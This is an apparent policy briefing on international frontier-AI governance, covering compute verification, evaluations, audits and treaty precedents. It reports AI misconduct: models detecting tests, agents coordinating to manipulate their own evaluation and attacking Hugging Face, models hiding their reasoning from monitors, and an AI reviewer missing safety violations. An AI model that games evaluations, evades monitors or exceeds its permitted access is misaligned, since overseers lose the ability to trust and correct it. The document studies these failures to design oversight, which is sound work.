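Aviation safety resembles ordinary AI regulation more than arms control does, because nobody is trying to build a weapon. Every country wants foreign aircraft to be safe, but none can supervise every foreign airline.

In November 1944 more than fifty governments met in Chicago to agree rules for flying after the war. Britain wanted an international authority to share out routes and limit the number of flights, because it feared that American airlines would dominate. The United States wanted more open competition. The conference largely set that dispute aside and settled the technical rules in about five weeks. Britain and the United States agreed on routes separately, in Bermuda in 1946. Burnham could likewise keep disputes over chip exports and digital taxes out of the Compact.

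The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal that sets minimum standards. Each country puts the standards into its own law and has to tell ICAO where its rules differ. Countries accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crew if the certificates meet those standards. But for decades nobody checked systematically whether governments were applying them.

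In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The crash prompted the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to examine how well foreign governments supervised the airlines that flew to America, and it set up a formal programme in 1992. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) followed with voluntary reviews of its members, which it made compulsory in 1999.

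ICAO audits states rather than airlines. Its auditors check whether the country has an adequate aviation law, a regulator with enough money and qualified staff, and a working system for licensing pilots and airlines. They also look at files to see whether the regulator follows up the faults it finds. The government then writes a plan to correct its shortcomings. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but it publishes each state's scores and issues a public warning if a government leaves a serious danger uncorrected.

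The United States enforces ICAO standards by restricting airlines from countries whose aviation supervision does not meet them. The FAA puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2. A Category 2 country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico was moved to Category 2 in May 2021, so its airlines could not expand in their most important foreign market while travel was recovering from the pandemic. The Mexican government changed its aviation law, and the country returned to Category 1 in September 2023.

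Trager and colleagues designed jurisdictional certification for AI with this arrangement in mind. Because auditors would mostly read a regulator's files, a small team could cover many countries. But this requires each country to have a regulator to audit, and the UK has none for frontier AI developers.

Aviation regulators also know much more than AI regulators about what makes their technology safe. They have a century of engineering and accident reports, and a crash is hard to conceal. An AI auditor could confirm that a regulator had followed its procedures without knowing whether those procedures would stop a dangerous model.

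Even in aviation, trust in the leading country's regulator can be misplaced. Other countries largely relied on the FAA's approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China was the first to ground the model, Britain closed its airspace to it the next day, and the United States grounded it a day later. A system of recognition for AI would concentrate trust in an American regulator in the same way.

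Britain could protect its passengers in 2019 because an aircraft needs permission to enter its airspace. A model on a foreign server needs no such permission, so a British ban would have the same effect only if other countries acted too. They would need to trust Britain's testers enough to act within days.

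## Whether compliance by AI developers can be checked

Foreign governments would act within days on a British warning only if they trusted the measurement behind it. An agreement on frontier AI could require checks on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, what the model can do, or whether the developer follows agreed safety practices. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Safety practices are closer to what Burnham wants to control, but nobody can check them properly without access inside the company.

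### Counting computing power

Engineers estimate training compute, C, with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure that Scher and colleagues use.

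Training a larger model, with 10¹² active parameters, on 2 × 10¹³ tokens would take about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a realistic average. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, each chip would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the developer would need some 39,000 chips.

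At 2025 prices, those chips would cost about $1.2 billion. Each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run would need about 55 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 175,000 British homes. With newer chips, the same work takes fewer machines and less power, but a run of this size would still leave traces.

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and their sales records show who bought them. If owners also had to report resales, a government could ask where all 39,000 chips were. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, proposed that the US government track data centres able to produce frontier models efficiently. American lawmakers are negotiating over a proposal, supported by Amodei, to track Nvidia's exported chips more closely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Tracking exports could help find a hidden cluster abroad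 but would reveal little about training in the United States, where most frontier models come from.

Electricity use is another clue. The grid operator knows how much power a site takes, and satellite images can show substations and cooling equipment. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, whereas demand from customers rises and falls. But the largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts, so a 55-megawatt training run could account for a small share of the power used at a site that mainly serves customers. Inspectors can use power readings to decide which sites to visit, but not to identify which programs the chips are running.

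To check compliance, inspectors would need records from the chips used to train models. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors an account of its training runs, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the snapshots.

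Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a site has 200,000 chips and a secret training run uses 39,000 of them. An inspector who examined the records of 20 randomly chosen chips would have a 99% chance of picking at least one used in the secret run. If the run used only 1% of the chips, that chance would fall to 18%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that the records are genuine and that inspectors know the site exists.

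In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI by six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Using several methods helps because a violator has to evade all of them. If three independent methods each missed half of all violations, together they would miss one in eight. But Baker and colleagues warned that some of the technology had not yet been built or stress-tested.

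### How a compute threshold ages

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about a ninth as much, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in two years.

| Years from now | Training compute for the same capability | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Power |
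| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 15 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 0.6 megawatts |

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips roughly as powerful as the H100. At the same rate of work, it could complete the amount of computation in the two-year figure in about two months. A machine that Britain already owns could then produce a capability that now requires one of the world's larger clusters.

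If a treaty body cut its compute threshold by two-thirds every year to keep up with more efficient training, after four years it would have to monitor anyone with about 400 chips, including universities and drug companies. Its inspectors would spend most of their time on harmless work. The EU, whose law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, faces the same choice between missing dangerous models and supervising ordinary ones. Compute thresholds are therefore most useful for the next few years, mainly to help governments decide which developers to examine more closely.

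OpenAI has proposed measuring capability more directly. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards under which a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. They favour setting the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score.

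A treaty would need scores that a rival could reproduce. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that different laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

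Critics see the same problem with Amodei's proposals. According to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, said the proposals depend on capability measures that nobody has finished developing. He argued that governments cannot enforce a ban on models above a threshold until those measures are finished.

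### What a test can prove

Evaluations are most conclusive when a model succeeds. If it breaks into a simulated network without cheating, nobody can plausibly argue that it lacks the skill. A failure is less conclusive because the testers may have used poor prompts or given the model too little time. MIRI (2024) told the US government that no method could reliably rule out a capability even after training, because new prompts, extra software or further training can bring out abilities that nobody predicted.

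Taylor set up AISI's American counterpart and now runs an AI company. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argues that AI capabilities are growing quickly while the capacity to check them is not. He contrasts this summer's hacking incidents with new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that other people could check. Nobody can write a comparable proof that a model will never attack a hospital, so testers have to infer how it will behave from a limited number of trials.

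If a model behaves properly in all of 1,000 independent test runs, testers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time (three divided by the number of runs). If customers used that model a million times a day, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times daily. These figures assume that the test resembles ordinary use.

The assumption is doubtful if the model can recognise a test. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, gave the prime minister a recent example on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 85% of AISI's test runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested. *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) notes that the testers had tried to disguise the tests. If AISI counted only the other 15% of 1,000 clean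 runs, the 0.3% bound would rise to 2%, and even in some of those runs the model might have had suspicions it did not reveal.

The tests can still help to compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. The company expected them to behave better in tests than in real use, but they obeyed warnings more often in real use. Models that scored higher in the test also tended to behave better outside it. OpenAI was studying its own products, so an outside tester should repeat the work before a government relies on it.

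For now, tests can expose a breach or show that one model behaves worse than another, but they cannot prove that a developer has complied. An agreement could therefore make a failed test grounds for delaying a release, while still requiring developers whose models pass to monitor them and report incidents.

### Checks inside the company

An auditor compares what a company does with what it has promised. If a developer's policy requires approval before any agent reaches the internet, the auditor can sample agents that did and ask who approved each one. This check doesn't require agreement about how dangerous the model is, but the auditor needs access to logs and staff, and the company may prefer to choose which ones the auditor sees.

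In a September letter to US Senate leaders, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that audits must be mandatory and independent (ARI 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of audit, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Rival states would probably want something close to the highest level, whereas a voluntary G20 scheme could start near the lowest.

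Occasional audits also miss much of what happens between visits. According to ai-monitor's summary of the AISI letter, developers now use their most capable models internally for months before any outside tester sees them, and may never release some of them. An embedded evaluator, who works at the company but answers to somebody else, could follow this use as it happens. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). 10 Downing Street did not include those words in its published guardrail.

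Amodei also wants evaluators embedded in AI companies, working for the government or for private organisations that it licenses. He suggests bank supervision as a model. Supervisors of large banks read internal documents, question managers and can see problems long before the public does, but they do not always make the bank fix them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Evaluators at AI companies would need a regulator willing to act on their warnings. Limiting their terms might help prevent loyalty to the company.

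Evaluators would also need the right to report what they found. Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good reasons to redact such evidence, since a full account might help an attacker. An agreement could allow redactions in the public version but guarantee that the regulator received the whole report.

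An embedded team could not read every log. About 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. An automated system had flagged about 100,000 logs, and people had looked at about 50 of them. Reviewers presumably chose the most worrying ones, but an inspector would want to know how they chose.

The obvious way to review the logs is to use AI, as companies already do, but an AI reviewer can miss many violations. When AISI asked GPT-6.2 Astra to review another model's transcripts, it missed 19% of the known safety violations. It missed 51% when it could also see the other model's written reasoning. An auditor who relied on such a reviewer might certify a company that had broken its own rules hundreds of times. Human auditors would have to plant known violations among the logs and measure how many the reviewer found.

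Incident reports cost less and cover models that a company never releases. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026) says that people gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos, and that checks before release are therefore necessary but not enough. It recommends that companies report incidents and near misses whether or not a model is on sale.

But a company can report only the incidents it notices. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other spent five days coordinating to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found out after Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have started only then. A reporting duty therefore has to come with a duty to monitor agents and keep complete logs, and auditors should check the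 monitoring and the logs before an incident occurs.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has noticed but not reported. In late 2026 the news site Axios cited more than two dozen sources in a report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some of the models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot confirm their claims. With legal protection and a confidential route to a regulator, the sources could have handed over logs for experts to examine.

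### What AISI's letter means for human control

Burnham's guardrail on human control requires that AI do "what we want" and that people be able to notice a failure and intervene. The day before he announced it, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to him that no known method ensures that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend" (quoted by Faisal). They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques could make more capable systems safe.

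The letter is mainly about AI that helps to build its successors. Anthropic told the AI Security Institute that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. OpenAI said that each of its researchers directed agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. The developers supplied these figures, and nobody has independently audited them. An agreement could require developers to report such evidence in a standard form, which governments will need if they want to know how quickly AI is replacing people in this work. According to the institute's *Technical primer*, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

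The letter is also cautious about the future. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia reports that shortages of computing power and training data, and the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. AISI's directors do not claim to know when, or by how much, development will speed up. Their statement about control describes existing models, so it does not depend on the forecast.

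If G20 leaders took the first part of the guardrail literally, no developer could honestly claim to comply with it. Regulators would then have to ban every frontier model or accept promises they knew nobody could keep. A workable rule would therefore state what developers must do and treat obedient AI as the aim.

| Duty on the developer | What an outsider could check | What could still go wrong |
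| --- | --- | --- |
| Be able to stop every copy of a model that it runs | How long an unannounced shutdown takes | Somebody may have copied the model elsewhere |
| Keep complete logs of what agents do | Whether a sample matches independent network records | The logs may not explain why an agent acted |
| Have people review a set share of serious alerts | How many they reviewed, and whether a second reviewer agrees | The monitoring system may have missed the worst cases |
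| Have a named person approve new permissions for a model | The approvals, and what the approvers understood | People may approve requests faster than they can assess them |

These duties would cover detecting when a model is going wrong and intervening, the parts of the guardrail that people can practise. Shutdown drills are the most promising because they measure how many minutes a shutdown takes, and that result does not depend on the model's motives. But a developer could carry out every duty in the table and still lose control of a model that hid what it was doing.

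Opinions differ on how much that remaining risk matters. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) consider hard guarantees from the technology practically impossible, and would regulate how people use AI and the consequences. Their approach suits a faulty medical assistant, because a hospital can limit what it does and correct its mistakes, but it is less suited to Burnham's worst case, where an AI builds its successor inside a laboratory and there is no customer use for a regulator to restrict.

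In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) goes further and says developers should probably slow down now. He was head of safety at the American counterpart of AISI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In lectures in November, he argued that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. If a failure could be irreversible, as he fears, regulators should ask for evidence of safety before a risky step, because good logs afterwards would not be enough.

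A rule could combine the two approaches by applying the stricter one to a few actions. The Business Times reported that Amodei wants Congress to stop developers using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days. An embedded evaluator could check compliance from records of which models had worked on the training code. The waiting period would give testers time to examine a model before it helped train its successor, though it would not prove that the model was safe. Negotiators would also need to define which model counted as the latest, because developers would have a strong reason to dispute it.

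### What Britain could fund or build

Negotiators have many lists of possible methods for checking compliance, but they lack measured error rates. A useful test could start on Isambard-AI before the Manchester summit, with one team running secret training jobs and another trying to find them from power readings, network traffic and chip records. The teams should report false alarms as well as missed jobs. If inspectors checked 1,000 sites a month and wrongly suspected 1% of them, they would make ten false accusations every month, and governments would soon stop listening to them.

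Britain could also try embedded evaluators at Google DeepMind in London, where British law applies to the staff. Twenty specialists at £150,000 each, including overheads, would cost £3 million a year, which is small next to AISI's budget. The government should pay them itself or through a levy, so that the company could not threaten their income. Google might resist being the only company with government evaluators in its offices, and ministers would have a better case if Amodei agreed to some at Anthropic's London office.

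The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 already gives whistleblowers in Britain some protection. Ministers keep a list of bodies to which workers can take concerns without first going to their employer, and could add AISI to it for frontier AI. AISI would need staff who can protect a source and assess technical evidence. The change would do little for an engineer in California, although Britain could ask other G20 members to offer similar protection.

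AISI can also describe what auditors should look for. Its promised draft standards will cover monitoring, risk management and openness about automated research, according to Inc. Russia. The standards will be voluntary, but an auditor could use them to ask every company the same questions. Auditors hired under the White House accord do not have to do this.

A monitoring device for AI chips would take longer. Chips training a large model must exchange a lot of data, so a sealed device on the network could record how many were working together without copying the model. This would fit the work on verification hardware that the government plans to explore. But neither the United States nor China would trust a sealed device from a British laboratory, and each would worry that the other could use it to spy. Britain would therefore have to publish the design, let both countries build their own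 copies, and pay independent engineers to try to break it.

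## Whether an agreement can work without the United States and China

Most of the machines that train frontier models are in the United States and China, and nobody can install monitoring devices on them unless those governments allow it. Both governments now say that people must stay in control of AI, but they disagree about who should write the rules, and each suspects the other of wanting rules that favour its own side.

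### What Washington wants

President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Shenzhen in November 2026 he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". The Carolina Principles reflect the same dislike of new regulators.

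He seems to object to rules that other countries help to make. His own government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June and persuaded six companies to promise audits in September. In a November speech, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Washington may therefore accept a safeguard it has negotiated with one rival and can abandon, but reject the same safeguard from an international body.

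Some American developers want more restraint than their government does. Amodei has proposed measures to manage the pace of frontier development. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path". Such statements weaken the argument that regulation would hurt American companies, because some of those companies' leaders say they are worried. But a leading developer may also like rules that slow down its competitors, and Beijing is likely to interpret the statements that way.

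### What Beijing wants

China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Many countries that use AI but build little of it have a say at the UN, and China can expect more support there than in a group that Washington's allies have chosen. China's foreign ministry also calls talks with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

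China has also created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in attendance. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Arabic news site Arab48 also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries.

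The organisation will be headquartered in Shanghai and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no tests, inspections or limits on developers, so for now the organisation looks better suited to spreading AI than to restraining it. Its membership still matters to Burnham. At least four founders (China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia) belong to the G20. Kazakhstan also signed the Call for Control, so countries evidently do not feel obliged to join only one group.

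Chinese officials have long suspected that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that they see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They have some grounds for suspicion. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Bessent has also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead.

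Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That is almost exactly the central principle of the Manchester Compact. Burnham could probably get Xi to endorse it, but negotiators would still face the dispute over chips when they discussed what the principle required.

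### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held dedicated talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, people who attended said the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. That November the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing.

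Anthropic's Mythos changed that in the spring of 2026, because its ability to attack computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

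Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, neither of which defines an incident. The texts use different names for the technology ("SI" and "AI") and different timing for the next exchange ("by" and "in" November).

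Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would also have to agree when to tell each other about incidents and have technical staff to deal with the reports. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission.

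Warning another government would be difficult in a case like July's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI learned about from the victim. If the agents had broken into a hospital in Shanghai, Washington could not have warned Beijing until somebody at OpenAI had noticed and told the US government. A frank warning might also reveal what an American model could do, or which software was vulnerable. Triolo said that whether the channel lasted would depend on protecting such information.

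Progress since September has been modest. In November Bessent still described the channel as something the two governments were setting up. On 20 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, he said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it. It is also unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting.

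Unrelated disputes could also harm the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the US-China trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Washington suspended its technology deal with Britain, a close ally, over food and industrial goods, and it has many more disputes with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

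### Could Britain mediate?

In December 2025 the British Foreign Policy Group and the Centre for the Governance of AI held a meeting on Britain's place in AI diplomacy. Tiffany Perry, a research fellow, had reviewed the literature and interviewed experts to find out how Britain could help defuse an AI crisis between the United States and China. According to the British Foreign Policy Group's *Expert roundtable*, she looked for the conditions that make dialogue feasible and proposed preparatory steps. The published summary does not list them, so it gives ministers little guidance.

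The experts at the meeting agreed that the British government needed more people who understand China. That advice is sound whether or not Britain mediates, because officials who cannot follow a Chinese developer's technical reports will struggle to explain them to anybody. Another fellow, Vidya Ramesh, proposed at the same meeting that Britain use its technology deal with Washington for closer integration on national security. Ministers could follow both fellows' advice, but the closer Britain came to American security agencies, the less Beijing would trust it as a go-between.

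The United States and China have also started talking without British help, which leaves Britain a smaller role than the one Perry studied. It could do technical work that neither country wants to accept from the other. Nuclear regulators, for example, rate accidents on an international scale that goes up to 7, so that foreign officials can tell how serious one is. Britain could draft a similar scale for AI and ask American and Chinese engineers to grade the same 20 hypothetical incidents. If the engineers disagreed on half of them, the two governments would know to refine their threshold before they had to use it.

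A deal between the United States and China alone could harm Britain by excluding it. Suppose an American AI agent found a weakness in widely used hospital software. Washington might warn Beijing through the new channel and tell London days later. The two powers might also agree to keep their strongest models from third countries and justify this as a safety measure. In August 1967, American and Soviet negotiators presented other countries with identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those countries won some changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, but the treaty still allowed only some countries to keep nuclear weapons.

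Even so, Britain would be safer with a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that restrained most frontier developers than with no agreement. Britain is unlikely to be included in every meeting. Burnham could more realistically ask both governments to warn any G20 member about incidents that put its systems at risk, and to let other countries join the agreement later.

### How the Montreal Protocol brought in nearly everyone

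The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with about two dozen signatories, and every UN member has since ratified it. It protects the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, by phasing out chemicals such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1985, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey had reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring.

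Members promised to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed not to import refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from non-members. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was following the rules.

These limits were powerful because the protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. A country that stayed out would give up most of its suppliers and customers to keep a product that was going out of use. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that countries lost more by staying out each time another country joined.

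Poorer countries, which had caused little of the damage, got ten extra years to comply. In London in June 1990, members agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Companies could also make money from replacements for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it was already looking for substitutes. The British government and ICI, the main British producer, at first resisted deep cuts, but Britain changed its position and hosted the London meeting.

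The fund is the part of the ozone agreement that a coalition on AI could copy most easily. It had at most $80 million a year, about the same as AISI's budget now, although a dollar then bought more than twice as much. A similar sum could pay for testers in countries that have none and for the computers they need. It would give those countries a reason to work with the coalition as well as with the organisation in Shanghai.

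The trade limits would be much harder to copy without the United States, because a coalition of customers has few frontier models to withhold. Jurisdictional certification depends on the same threat of exclusion. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15%. The sample was incomplete, but an AI treaty that took effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's computing power had joined could probably start without China, but could not start without the United States.

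### What the Mine Ban Treaty achieved without the great powers

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, was tired of negotiations in which any government could block progress. He invited willing countries to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines by the end of the following year, and 122 signed in December 1997. The United States stayed out after the others refused to give it an exception for Korea and more time to comply. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

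The treaty has still done a lot of good. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and about thirty countries have cleared their known minefields. Open trade in the weapons almost stopped, even among countries that had not signed. Mines and other abandoned explosives killed or injured an estimated 20,000 or more people a year in the late 1990s, but monitors recorded fewer than 4,000 casualties in 2013. The number has since risen, to more than 6,000 in 2024, largely because of wars in countries such as Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine.

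Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country leave during a war.

Three of the five, Estonia, Latvia and Finland, later signed the Call for Control, and Finland's president helped to launch it. Their governments had decided that they could not give up mines while a dangerous neighbour was using them. A promise by middle powers not to use the strongest AI in their own defence would probably break down for the same reason. Testing models and sharing warnings do not weaken a country's defence, so members would have less reason to stop when relations with Russia or China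 got worse.

A ban on mines also protects people in the country that adopts it, because mines mostly hurt those who live near them. A British ban on frontier training would do much less to protect British hospitals, since an attacker could use a model trained abroad.

### What a four-month gap means for an agreement

Substitute chemicals made the Montreal Protocol's rules cheaper to obey, but open-weight models make AI rules easier to avoid. A country or criminal who cannot get the best closed model can soon download an open-weight model that is about as capable. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones, which is at the short end of AISI's range of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

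The gap limits how long members could delay a model without losing their lead. Suppose they require 60 days of independent testing, and an American developer has a model ready on 1 March. Without the rule, the company could release it that day and would expect a comparable open-weight model around 1 July. With the rule, it would release the model on 30 April, only two months before the free rival appeared. A four-month wait would use up the lead. A delay may shorten the lead by less than this, because developers of open models learn partly from the answers of closed ones and would have to wait for those too.

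Those 60 days would still be useful to defenders. Before the model went on sale, AISI could check it for dangerous capabilities, and trusted software companies could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. But by July, an attacker could have a similar model with none of the original's safeguards. An agreement that covered only closed models would therefore delay attackers by months, and governments would have to use that time for repairs.

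The gap also makes exclusion a weak punishment. AISI once estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks about 70% as long. Most businesses could accept that, although the difference would be larger at the faster rate AISI has since found.

Limits on chips last longer, because people need chips to run an open model as well as to train one. But the United States already limits the chips China can buy, so a threat to do so would not persuade Beijing to sign anything. TechRadar quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with an American licence, because they are trying to build their own. He thinks they are many years behind. An offer to relax the limits might persuade Beijing, as the fund helped to do in 1991. But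 in September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, indicated that he saw no reason to ease them, according to Business Standard.

### What each power's membership would add

| Who joins the middle powers | What the agreement could cover | What would stay outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither power | Shared warnings, tests of models already on sale, and what member governments buy | The development of nearly all frontier models |
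| The United States | Tests of most closed frontier models before release, and the sale of most advanced chips | Chinese open-weight models, a few months behind |
| China | Tests of many leading open-weight models before anyone can download them | The most capable closed models, and most of the world's AI computing |
| Both | Nearly all frontier training, including its pace | Secret projects, and new developers elsewhere as training gets cheaper |

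If neither the United States nor China joined, the members would mainly gain information. Australia could tell Kenya how an agent broke into Australian health records, and Britain could show both countries how to test for the same behaviour. Governments could also refuse to buy models that no independent body had examined. These measures would help even if the United States and China ignored them. A small group could agree on them quickly, as the group led by Canada did on landmines, but they would not stop a company from training a model.

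American membership would improve safety more than any other country's, because it would bring most closed frontier models under the pre-release testing rule. It would also be hard to keep. American companies would lose half their lead over open models during a 60-day test, and would complain to Congress that their Chinese competitors did not have to wait. The rule would probably survive only if the delay stayed much shorter than the lead, so members would need to measure the lead regularly and be willing to shorten the test.

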